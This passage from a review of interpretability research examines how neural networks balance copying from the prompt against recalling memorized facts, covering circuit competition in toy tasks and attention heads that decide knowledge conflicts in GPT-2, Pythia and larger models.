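| Flip | The two labels in the prompt are swapped | Copying rather than recall |

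The Flip set consists of conflict inputs. If character X had label 24 in training and Y had 25, the prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When the third drawing shows X, copying gives 25 and recall gives 24. Accuracy on this set is the share of prompts for which the network gives the copied label.

Flip accuracy rose early in training, then fell to zero. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could use both strategies, and the balance shifted from copying toward recall.

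The strategy that remained was a hybrid that Singh and colleagues call *context-constrained in-weights learning*. The network could recall a label reliably only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Even in a run 16 times as long, it chose the right label on only 0.08% of the in-weights prompts, where guessing would give about 0.008%.

### The same second layer with a different first layer

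The early strategy uses an induction head, in which first-layer heads record at each label which drawing came just before it.

In the hybrid strategy, the second-layer heads still attend to a label and copy it, but now they attend to the label that was paired with the character during training, regardless of which drawing is next to it. At the label positions, the first-layer heads now attend to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. Singh and colleagues suspect that this converts each label into a typical representation of its character, which the second layer can compare with the last drawing, but they could not verify this directly.

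They tested the division of roles by combining layers from different stages of training. A network with the first layer from an earlier stage and the second layer from the end of training behaved much as the original had at the earlier stage. This held for every stage after the second-layer circuit had first formed. When they instead kept the first layer fixed and swapped in later versions of the second, the behavior hardly changed. The switch from copying to recall therefore happened in the first layer.

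An ablation showed how closely the finished network's layers depend on each other. An attention head computes a *query* at the current position, and a *key* and a *value* at each position it could attend to. The match between query and key determines how much attention a position receives, and the value is what the head copies from it. The researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the queries, keys and values in turn. Before any removal, accuracy on the context-constrained set was 98.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

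| First-layer contribution removed from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Second-layer values | 59.3% |
| Second-layer keys | 57.5% |
| Second-layer queries | 95.4% |

A network with only one layer can learn the hybrid strategy, so the strategy doesn't inherently need information from an earlier layer. Its dependence on an earlier layer makes sense, though, if it shares a circuit with the induction head, which does need that information.

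Sharing helped in-context learning develop. The researchers made a dataset in which labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that only copying could work. A new network made little progress on it for a long time, but it learned to copy quickly when given a fixed second layer from the finished network. The researchers also tried second layers from a network trained only on context-constrained prompts, where copying never works. Second layers saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences allowed in-context learning to develop, while earlier and later ones did not.

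The hybrid strategy can also prevent in-context learning. When a network had fully developed this strategy before moving to the ordinary training data, copying never appeared. Singh and colleagues call this mix of cooperation and competition *coopetition*, a term from game theory.

### A minimal model of coopetition

To check that these few ingredients could produce the observed sequence, the researchers built a mathematical model with four lists of numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Copying requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be right, and the hybrid strategy requires *d*, *b* and *c*. The shared lists *b* and *c* stand for the second layer, while *a* and *d* stand for the two roles of the first. Training adjusts all four lists to reduce the loss

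$$\mathcal{L} = (E_{\text{copy}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{hybrid}} + \alpha\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2$$

Here *E*<sub>copy</sub> is the squared distance between the product of *a*, *b* and *c* and its correct value, and *E*<sub>hybrid</sub> is the same for *d*, *b* and *c*. The last term represents the competition for the first layer. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, so this term is zero only if every number in *a* or every number in *d* is zero.

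The researchers gave *d* 160 numbers and the other lists 20 each, which makes the hybrid strategy slower to learn. With μ and α both set to 0.1, the loss can reach zero only if the hybrid strategy is perfect and *a* is zero. In simulations, *a* approached its correct value first. *d* developed more slowly, and as it did, *a* fell back to zero, much as in-context learning had faded in the transformer. When the researchers set μ to zero, either strategy could bring the loss to zero, and the one learned faster stayed.

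They designed the model to reproduce the transformer's behavior, so its success at that is weak evidence. But the model also showed the hybrid strategy briefly getting worse just as copying was nearly complete, which they had not looked for. They then found a similar dip in the transformer's own error curve.

The model also suggested that in-context learning would last if the hybrid strategy lost its advantage at the end of training. In the original data, the last drawing and its match in the prompt were usually different drawings of the same character. That variation makes copying harder, whereas recall compares the last drawing with a label that never varies. When the researchers used the same drawing both times, in-context learning persisted. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, where copying showed no sign of declining by the end of the run.

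The strategy a network uses at the end of an experiment may change with more training. In some two-layer networks with MLPs, in-context learning disappeared and later came back.

### Four ways to predict the next state

Models in the Omniglot experiment have two main strategies. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) introduced a task with four strategies and described trained models as combinations of these strategies. The task is based on *Markov chains*, which are random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used this task to find the circuit behind each strategy.

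One experiment used a fixed set of random Markov chains over ten states. Each training sequence came from one of these chains, and a two-layer transformer had to predict every next state. The transformer could memorize the chains and identify which one it was seeing, or it could generalize by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself. Either way, it could use *one-point* statistics (how often each state occurs) or *two-point* statistics (how often one state follows another).

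An invented example with two states, A and B, shows how the four predictors differ. Suppose there are only two training chains. The first repeats the current state 90% of the time, and the second switches states 90% of the time. The prompt is A B B B B A.

The two-point generalizing predictor uses what followed A earlier in the prompt. A was followed only once, by B. The formula adds 1 to each state's count so that a single observation doesn't produce certainty, which gives B a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%.

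The two-point memorizing predictor weights each training chain by how likely that chain is to produce the prompt, which contains two switches and three repeats. This probability is 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.00729 for the first chain and 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.00081 for the second. The first chain is nine times as likely, so it gets a weight of 0.9 and the second gets 0.1. The predicted probability that A comes next is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

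| Predictor | Calculation | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| One-point generalizing | Two As in six states: (2 + 1)/(6 + 2) | 38% |
| Two-point generalizing | A followed A in none of one case: (0 + 1)/(1 + 2) | 33% |
| One-point memorizing | Both chains contain A half the time, so it cannot tell them apart | 50% |
| Two-point memorizing | The first chain is nine times as likely | 82% |

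A longer prompt can make the disagreement worse. After ten repetitions of A B B B B followed by another A, the two-point generalizing predictor assigns a probability of 92% to B, while the memorizing predictor assigns a probability of about 90% to A. Neither training chain behaves like this prompt, but the memorizing predictor has only those two chains as options.

On long sequences from a training chain, both two-point predictors approach the true probabilities. The memorizing predictor gets there sooner, because identifying a known chain takes less evidence than estimating a new one. With 128 training chains, Gibson and colleagues found that the ideal two-point memorizing predictor was close to its best after about 100 states, while the generalizing predictor needed about 10,000 to become comparable.

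### How the circuits work

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by ablating one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. Both one-point circuits begin with the first attention layer averaging over the whole sequence, which gives the frequency of each state. The generalizing circuit then uses the first MLP to turn these frequencies directly into a prediction. The memorizing circuit uses both MLPs to combine the frequencies with the current state and retrieve the transition probabilities of a stored chain.

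The two-point generalizing circuit is a version of the induction head. Its second attention layer averages the states that followed every earlier occurrence of the current state, rather than copying what followed just one. The second MLP converts this average into a prediction.

The two-point memorizing circuit has a different structure, which the researchers call *encoder-pool-decoder*. The first attention layer and first MLP encode each pair of neighboring states as a list of numbers. The second attention layer averages these lists over the sequence. The second MLP combines the average with the current state to decode a prediction. In symbols,

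$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the state at position *i*, λ is the encoder, φ is the average and ψ is the decoder. The average φ is a *task vector*, a compact representation of which chain produced the sequence.

The encoder needs an MLP so that it can give each pair of states its own code. If the code for "A then B" were just a code for A plus a code for B, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred, and the order of states would be lost.

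To test this account, the researchers gave the network a sequence from one chain and replaced the resulting task vector with one from another chain's sequence. The network then predicted the next state from the first sequence's current state, using the second chain's probabilities. The task vector therefore selects which memorized chain the network uses.

An encoder-pool-decoder circuit can also generalize. A simplified network containing only this circuit predicted new chains as well as the ideal predictor after it was trained on a very large number of chains, with a task vector big enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. Finding this kind of circuit in a network is therefore not enough to tell whether the network is memorizing.

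### The race between circuits

The number of training chains determined the order in which the predictors appeared.

| Training chains | Order during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | One-point generalizing, one-point memorizing, two-point memorizing |
| About 94 to 7,000 | One-point generalizing, two-point generalizing, two-point memorizing |
| More than about 7,000 | One-point generalizing, two-point generalizing |

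Gibson and colleagues explain the first threshold as a race between memorization and the two-point generalizing circuit. Memorization takes longer when there are more chains to learn, but the circuit forms at about the same time however many there are. It appears suddenly because its two attention patterns are of little use separately, since the first layer records the previous state and the second layer matches against that record. In a simplified model, weak statistical regularities in the data slowly strengthened both patterns until they worked together and the error dropped sharply.

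To describe the race, the researchers treat the network's prediction as a mixture of two circuits' predictions:

$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

The weight ϑ lies between 0 and 1. Training raises it when circuit *a* gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit *b* does, and lowers it when *b* does better. The weight also scales how strongly training improves each circuit. If ϑ is 0.9, circuit *b* receives a tenth of the training signal it would receive alone. If the weight changes faster than the circuits develop, a circuit can extend a small early lead even if it would be less accurate after full training. The equation is an idealization, and the researchers did not measure ϑ in the transformer.

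They tested the explanation by changing how quickly each circuit formed. In one experiment, they cut the training signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal strength, so the generalizing circuit formed more slowly. The first threshold roughly doubled, and the network memorized sets of chains on which it would otherwise have generalized. This is good evidence for a race, because the intervention changed neither the network's architecture nor how it computes a prediction from given parameters.

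In the other experiment, they sped up memorization by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret, since this information could make memorization more accurate as well as faster.

Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting values of the parameters. With 94 chains, some of 64 otherwise identical networks formed the generalizing circuit early and others never did. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) also found sharp boundaries between starting values that led to different circuits. Their three-layer transformer could build an induction head from any two of its layers, and it was hard to predict which two it would use. One circuit seemed to benefit from a large starting value in a part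 it did not use, probably because that part hindered a competing circuit.

The second threshold seems to reflect limited capacity rather than speed. As the number of chains approached about 7,000, the time between generalizing and memorizing grew so steeply that the researchers expect a network trained on more chains than that never to memorize them. A separate estimate, based on how many chains the network memorized, put the limit near 5,000. Both are extrapolations, since a network that has not yet memorized might do so with more training. In the simplified encoder-pool-decoder network, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the limit about tenfold, but changing the encoder's depth had little effect. The limit therefore seems to come from storing and retrieving the chains, not from telling them apart.

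### How the data can starve a circuit

Musat and colleagues derived a formula for how much one solution slows another. They studied a two-layer transformer that predicts the second word of a pair. Common words usually have a fixed partner that the network can memorize, while rare words have partners that it can only find in the prompt. Let *r* be the share of rare words, and *v* the share of common words that appear with an unusual partner. Once the network has memorized the usual partners, the training signal for in-context learning shrinks to a fraction

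$$r + (1-r)\,v$$

of its original strength. If 10% of words are rare and 20% of common words have unusual partners, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. The other 72% of examples no longer teach the network to use the prompt, because it already answers them from memory. The formula is exact only in the limit of complete memorization and a very large vocabulary.

The training signal for in-context learning roughly doubles if the relevant pair appears twice in a long prompt instead of once. Natural text often repeats names and phrases in this way.

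Memorization came first in this transformer, whereas copying came first in the Omniglot network. The difference probably comes from how hard the associations are to memorize. In the idealized word task, strengthening a single direction in the parameters improves recall of all the usual partners at once. But the Omniglot network had to learn labels for 12,800 classes of character from varied drawings. When Singh and colleagues used only 1,600 classes with five drawings each, in-context learning never appeared, which they attribute to faster memorization.

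### Could it be one solution, half learned?

These explanations all assume that separate circuits compete. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that a similar sequence can occur without such circuits. In its linear regression task, each prompt gives several examples of inputs *x* and outputs *y*, and the model must predict *y* for a new *x*. Each *y* is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x* plus noise, and the weights come from a limited set of training tasks. A memorizing solution finds the training tasks that best fit the examples, while a generalizing solution estimates the weights directly.

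Kernel regression predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and cannot develop new circuits, but it still generalized first and memorized later as the amount of training data grew. It first learned the average of the training tasks. Next it learned a simple term that multiplies each example's *y* by its *x* and by the new *x*, which is enough to approximate the right answer even on new tasks. It then learned more complicated terms that pulled its predictions toward the training tasks. On this account, the generalizing solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorizing one.

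The theory's complicated terms depend on how far the training tasks depart from a bell-shaped distribution, so it also predicts that transformers should memorize later when that departure is removed. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks each and varied one measure of the departure. With the usual amount, the transformer generalized and then began to memorize. With less, it began memorizing later, and with none, it generalized throughout training. Since the number of tasks never changed, task diversity, measured as a simple count, could not explain the difference.

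A change from generalizing to memorizing behavior does not by itself show that one circuit has replaced another. The Omniglot and Markov-chain studies have stronger evidence because they also changed individual parts of the networks. Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear regression with a particular distribution of inputs, and it may not extend to tasks that transformers solve with an induction head.

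### Changes during training and changes between inputs

A network may change strategy during training, and a trained network may also use different strategies on different inputs. These are separate claims, and most of the evidence above concerns the first. The fall in Flip accuracy and the order in which predictors appear on Markov chains both come from comparing a network with later versions of itself.

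In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on three tasks. In one, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next color. It can memorize the training urns and identify which one the balls came from, or it can use a general method and count the colors. The researchers predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly with a weighted average of a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one. The weights depended on the amount of training, the number of training tasks, and a tradeoff between each predictor's accuracy and its complexity. For a given trained model, the weights were the same on every input.

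Even when the weights on two predictors are fixed, the winner can change with the input. In the invented Markov-chain example, suppose a finished network always gives the two-point memorizing predictor a weight of 0.6 and the generalizing one 0.4. On A B B B B A, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.33, or about 63%, so the network predicts A, as the memorizing predictor does. Removing one B gives A B B B A, which both training chains explain equally well. The memorizing predictor now gives A a probability of 50%, and the network's probability of A falls to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.33, or about 43%. The network therefore predicts B, as the generalizing predictor does.

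The word-pair transformer of Musat and colleagues can answer from memory for common words, but only from the prompt for rare ones. Ablations confirmed that each mechanism works without the other. The network needs no switch to treat common and rare words differently, because the memory mechanism doesn't favor any answer for a rare word.

The Omniglot network also varied between inputs. Partway through training, its Flip accuracy was about 50%, so it gave the copied label on roughly half of the conflict prompts and the recalled label on the rest. The average isn't enough to tell what distinguished the two groups. The strategies may have been almost equally strong on every prompt, so that small differences between drawings decided the result.

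In the Markov-chain experiment, a network trained on more than about 256 chains memorized only some of them. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized if the network predicted its sequences better than the ideal two-point generalizing predictor could. This test measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the network switches off the generalizing circuit for memorized chains or adds its contribution to the memorizing circuit's.

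## When the prompt contradicts what the model remembers, which wins?

Pretrained language models, like the small networks trained on artificial tasks, can answer from memory or from the prompt. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model can recall "Apple" from training or copy "Google" from the prompt. It should follow the prompt when a user supplies a fact that has changed since training, but not when an attacker supplies a false statement.

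### Familiar countries and familiar cities

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested this conflict with capital cities. They paired 248 countries with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. For example, they told a model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They tested GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appeared in it.

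The models gave the remembered capital more often for countries that were common in the training text. They were less likely to give the false city from the prompt when that city was common, such as Beijing, than when it was rare, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models relied more on memory, and as model size increased, this shift appeared first for the most common countries. These findings are correlations, since nobody retrained a model with more mentions of Poland, for example, to see whether its answers changed.

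Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models again tended to favor memory, but common countries had a clear advantage in only 17 models. In Qwen3-32B, the largest, the country's frequency made no difference. The Qwen3 models trained on about 120 times as much text as Pythia, so they may have learned even rare facts well. The frequency estimates may also be wrong for these models, because their training text is not public and the researchers had to use general word frequencies instead.

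A model can seem to favor the prompt over its memory when it has no relevant memory. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters who wrote certain books, with no false statement in the prompt, the models never gave the right name. If these models repeat a false author from the prompt, they may not remember the real one. Capitals are a better test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them.

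### Changing the answer through one attention head

Yu and colleagues then looked for attention heads that affected which city the model output. For each head in Pythia-1.4B, they compared how much it raised the logits of the remembered city and the city in the prompt. They used 200 prompts to pick out a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19. They then multiplied each head's output by a constant on the full set of prompts.

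The unmodified model gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the remembered one 43%. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 changed these figures to 86.2% and 4%. It also removed the effect of how common a country was, so the model gave the prompt's false capital about as often for common countries as for rare ones.

A negative multiplier reverses a head's effect instead of just switching it off, so a head that made Warsaw more likely now makes it less likely. The experiment shows that one head can change the answer, but it exaggerates how much the head normally contributes. Getting the model to give the remembered answer was much harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%, perhaps because recall also depends on MLPs.

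The memory head was specific to geography. The words it promotes most strongly are largely place names and related terms. Yu and colleagues tried the same multipliers on CounterFact, a collection of facts on many subjects with a false alternative for each. The model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer copied answers, and more that were neither.

### Following the iPhone prompt through GPT-2

Ortu and colleagues used CounterFact to build 10,000 "Redefine" prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 favored the answer copied from the prompt in 96% of cases, and Pythia did so in about 70%.

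The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and text position to see where copying pulled ahead. In GPT-2's early layers, the false answer was most visible at its own position in the first sentence, and the true answer at the position of the subject, here "iPhone". The first MLP roughly doubled the true answer's average logit at the subject in the second sentence, from 0.90 to 1.93. Later layers brought both answers to the last position, where the model predicts the next word, and their logits there rose from below 1 to around 15. The two logits stayed close until about the fifth layer, after which the copied answer led by a growing margin.

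The researchers then measured what each attention layer and MLP added to that lead:

$$\Delta = \text{logit added to "Google"} - \text{logit added to "Apple"}$$

A positive value favors copying and a negative value favors the fact. Attention contributed more than the MLPs. When Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the measurement, the largest values were about 1.3 for attention and 0.7 for MLPs.

Within the attention layers, a few heads had most of the effect. Two heads in layer 9 supplied 65% of that layer's push toward the copied answer. Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, supplied about 70% of the whole network's push toward the factual answer.

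These two "factual" heads favor "Apple" over "Google" mainly by lowering the logit of "Google", by an average of 1.13 and 1.05 respectively. They attend mainly to "Google" rather than "iPhone", and their contribution to the logit of "Apple" is below the average for their layers.

Ortu and colleagues tested this by changing single attention entries, the numbers that set how strongly a head reads from one position when it writes to another. In GPT-2's two factual heads, they multiplied by 5 the entry through which the last position reads the false answer, and the model's factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, changing three entries raised them from 30% to 50%. If the whole penalty comes from the changed entry in each head, the change in GPT-2 lowers the logit of "Google" by a further 4 × (1.13 + 1.05), or about 8.7, without directly raising that of "Apple". This figure is rough because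 it leaves out how the model rescales the stream.

Removing the two heads had a much smaller effect, lowering factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. By this test, they determine the answer on only about 3.5% of prompts, and the model copies from the prompt on nearly all the others with or without them. Amplifying the heads shows only that they could determine the answer.

Ortu and colleagues' data also had a flaw. They meant to include only facts that the model knew, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 answered only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts correctly when the false statement was absent. Dotsinski and colleagues then assembled 6,098 prompts whose facts GPT-2 did know, and copying still won 95% of the time.

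### Do the "factual" heads recall facts?

In *Copy Suppression* (2024), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 7 in layer 10 on ordinary web text and proposed a different role for it. Suppose GPT-2 reads "All's fair in love and". Its earlier layers predict "love", copied from the text. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. They call the whole sequence, starting with the copying, "copy suppression".

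For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. When the researchers removed everything the head did except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. They did not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

A head that suppresses copies in general should suppress true ones too. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* with prompts that state a fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads recalled facts or suppressed only falsehoods, amplifying them should not reduce the share of correct answers. But GPT-2's share fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the attention entries by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied them by 10. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below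 70% with the multiplier at 10, where its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

Large multipliers can damage a model in ways unrelated to copying, so the researchers also amplified randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2, using the original false statements. The model mostly continued to copy with multipliers up to 10, which suggests the effect is specific to the heads they originally amplified.

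Amplifying the heads could produce many correct answers without the heads recalling facts, partly because many prompts contained the answer. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, it was in the subject's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the false answer "Google" suppressed, the model could copy "Microsoft" from the product's name. When Campregher and colleagues multiplied the entries by 10, GPT-2 gave the factual answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the fact nor the false statement. Pythia depended less on such hints, and its factual answers on prompts without them rose from about 30% to about 40%.

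So the jump from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 greatly overstates how much the intervention increased recall. A third mechanism, copying from the subject, was also active alongside the two that seemed to be competing. The same hints in the subject's name may explain why the true answer was detectable with the logit lens at the subject's position. Dotsinski and colleagues found no strong signal at that position in prompts about arts and entertainment, where the name rarely contains the answer.

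Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also confirmed that the competition in GPT-2 takes place mainly in later layers and depends on a few attention heads. Amplifying several factual heads together raised accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, and weakening the copying heads raised it further. They describe the factual heads as "copy regulators" that make copying less likely when the answer is false and more likely when it is true.

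Campregher and colleagues instead found that the heads suppress true copies as well. Both studies conclude that the heads act on copying, but their findings differ on whether the effect depends on the copied statement being false. The experiment with true statements tests this fairly directly, and its result favors the view that the heads suppress copying whether or not the statement is true, at least when the heads are much stronger than normal.

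### How wording changes the outcome

In the "Redefine" prompts, the second sentence repeats the first verbatim up to the answer, which is ideal for an induction head. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 then gave the factual answer about half the time, compared with 5% for the original prompts. The two sets of prompts did not cover exactly the same facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

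The table shows GPT-2's answers to both kinds of prompt, before and after the researchers multiplied the two attention entries by 5. They excluded prompts on which the unmodified model gave some other answer.

| Prompt | Attention entries | Factual | Copied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Repeated sentence | Multiplied by 5 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Question | Normal | 50% | 50% | 0% |
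| Question | Multiplied by 5 | 64% | 4% | 32% |

With the question format, amplifying the heads nearly eliminated copying, but the model gave the correct answer in fewer than a third of the cases where it stopped copying. This is further evidence that the heads suppress copying but do little to help recall.

Small changes to the prompt also affected the answers. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" lowered factual answers from 5.0% to 1.9%, while "Assess" raised them to 6.4%. "Fact Check" made GPT-2 slightly more likely to repeat the falsehood. Campregher and colleagues changed the sentence structure. When the false statement took the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and the second sentence kept its usual form, factual answers rose from 4% to 22%. When both sentences used the "Consider" form, they fell to 0.5%. The match between the two sentences therefore seems to strengthen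 copying more than either structure alone.

Ortu and colleagues also found that the model gave the true answer more often when the true and false words were closer in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. Pythia-6.9B did so for almost 45% of the most similar pairs.

Newer models are at least as sensitive to wording. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false capital followed by a question, it never gave the remembered answer. When they replaced the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the equivalent for another country), it gave the remembered answer 95% of the time. Testing only one of these formats would have suggested that the model almost always follows the prompt, or that it almost never does.

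Some of these effects don't fit a simple account of copying. Stating the false capital twice raised the share of copied answers to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model, as expected if repetition strengthens copying. But in Pythia-2.8B, inserting an unrelated passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question also raised the share, from 29% to 93%. Moving the passage to the start, so that the false statement came right before the question, lowered the share to 41%. An induction head that favored recent text would have the opposite effect. The same passage reduced copying in many Qwen3 and Ministral models, and its effect remains unexplained.

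### Larger models and less specialized heads

Separate heads for memory and context have also been reported beyond GPT-2 and Pythia. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads" and "context heads" in later layers. Removing heads of one type shifted models toward the other source. But *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that the same component can contribute to the use of both memory and context, so the division is less clean than the names suggest.

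In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head in layer 24 that favored the copied answer when the answer was a place and the factual answer when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was almost zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it. GPT-2's main heads varied in strength between subject areas, but each always favored the same kind of answer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, whose heads are less specialized, the best interventions by Dotsinski and colleagues raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The model may spread the computation over many heads, or the logit lens may miss the important ones. About half of the final logits for both answers appeared only in the last layer, which the researchers could not explain.

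Researchers can usually compare only the answers of the largest commercial models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and three other models on 450 factual questions. When one contradicting sentence came before the question, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In another version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the prompt introduced the sentence as a new source that disagreed. Claude then followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The prompts differed in more than one way, so the drop can't be attributed solely to the model having already answered.

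In that second version, all five models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. Each 2.7-fold increase in a subject's Wikipedia page views lowered the odds of following it by 31–40%. This resembles the frequency effect in Pythia, although page views are only a rough guide to what was in the models' training data. Explicit instructions had a larger effect. The models followed the false sentence nearly every time when told to answer only from the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

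### Is there a judge?

In GPT-2, the outcome looks much like a sum of separate effects. Some heads raise the copied answer's score, other parts of the network raise the remembered answer's score, and the suppressing heads lower the copied answer's score. Experiments on individual heads and layers found no component that compares the two answers and selects one. They did not include a search for a single direction in the residual stream that might control the choice.

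*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) gives a similar account of conflicts between two remembered facts. In all four models it covers, the conflict appeared in the last few layers. It tentatively concludes that different circuits retrieve different facts, and that the answer comes from the circuit the prompt activates most strongly.

But the contributions to the sum can affect one another. A copy-suppressing head responds to what earlier layers have predicted, so stronger copying can cause stronger suppression. If a researcher removes a copying head, the suppressing head suppresses less, and the output changes by less than the copying head's own contribution. On a task where GPT-2 must choose between two names, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this kind of compensation to copy suppression.

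Newer models that accept images as well as text show something closer to a gate. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave such models a written statement that contradicted a known fact, then asked about the subject by name or with a picture. They used only subjects the model could recognize and facts it could recall. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% when it showed a picture.

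To find out why, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's position to the contradicting statement. For named subjects, this moved the models strongly toward the remembered answer. Most of that shift disappeared when they repeated the block while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's position to their values from the normal run. Attention to the contradicting statement therefore normally suppresses recall in the MLPs. For pictures, blocking attention had little effect. The researchers propose that the model needs more layers to recognize what a picture shows, so the suppression comes too late to stop the MLPs from retrieving the fact.

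Researchers traced this mechanism in three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The gap between names and pictures varied a lot, and in Gemma-3-27B it was small for every type of question. But where the mechanism operates, the prompt weakens recall before the two answers meet in the final layers. A researcher who measured only the late attention heads would see a weak push toward the remembered answer and miss the earlier step that weakened it.

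## Can several mechanisms contribute to a single answer?

When a prompt contradicts a remembered fact, the competing mechanisms draw on different information, but a model can also have several mechanisms that use the same information. For example, a prompt might list who loves which food and then ask, "What does Tim love?" *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that language models use three mechanisms at once to find the answer in the list.

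### Three ways to find Tim's food

Suppose the list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". The *positional mechanism* identifies Tim's pair as the fourth and retrieves the food from the fourth pair. The *lexical mechanism* retrieves the food from whichever pair contains the name "Tim". The *reflexive mechanism* follows a pointer directly to the word "tea".

The pointer solves a problem with the question "Who loves tea?" Attention heads can only copy information from earlier positions to later ones. "Tim" comes before "tea" in the list, so the position of "Tim" can't record that Tim loves tea, and searching for a name labeled "tea" would fail. Instead, the position of "tea" stores a pointer to "Tim". The word "tea" in the question retrieves that pointer from the earlier "tea", and the last position uses it to find "Tim".

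Earlier research had attributed this kind of retrieval to the positional mechanism. The best evidence for this came from lists of only two or three pairs, and position explained the models' answers less well in lists of seven.

### Separating the mechanisms with one patch

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to "tea", so the answer doesn't show which ones the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore paired each prompt with a second one with a different order and different pairings.

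| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the second prompt and saved the residual stream at the last position, just before the layer where the model retrieves the food. They then patched it into the run on the original prompt. The patch carries whatever the model has computed about Ann's food, but the later layers must apply it to the original list.

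Ann is in the second pair of the second prompt, so if the patch carries a position, the model answers "jam", from the second pair of the original list. If the patch carries the name "Ann", the model finds Ann in the original list and answers "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model answers "pie", which is also in the original list. If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea". Each possibility produces a different answer.

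The answer "pie" could mean that the patch carried a pointer to "pie", or that the model had already retrieved the word and the patch carried the answer itself. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which appears nowhere in the original prompt. The patched model did not answer "cod", as expected if the patch carried a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, it did answer "cod". This result also rules out a separate mechanism that blocks words missing from the prompt.

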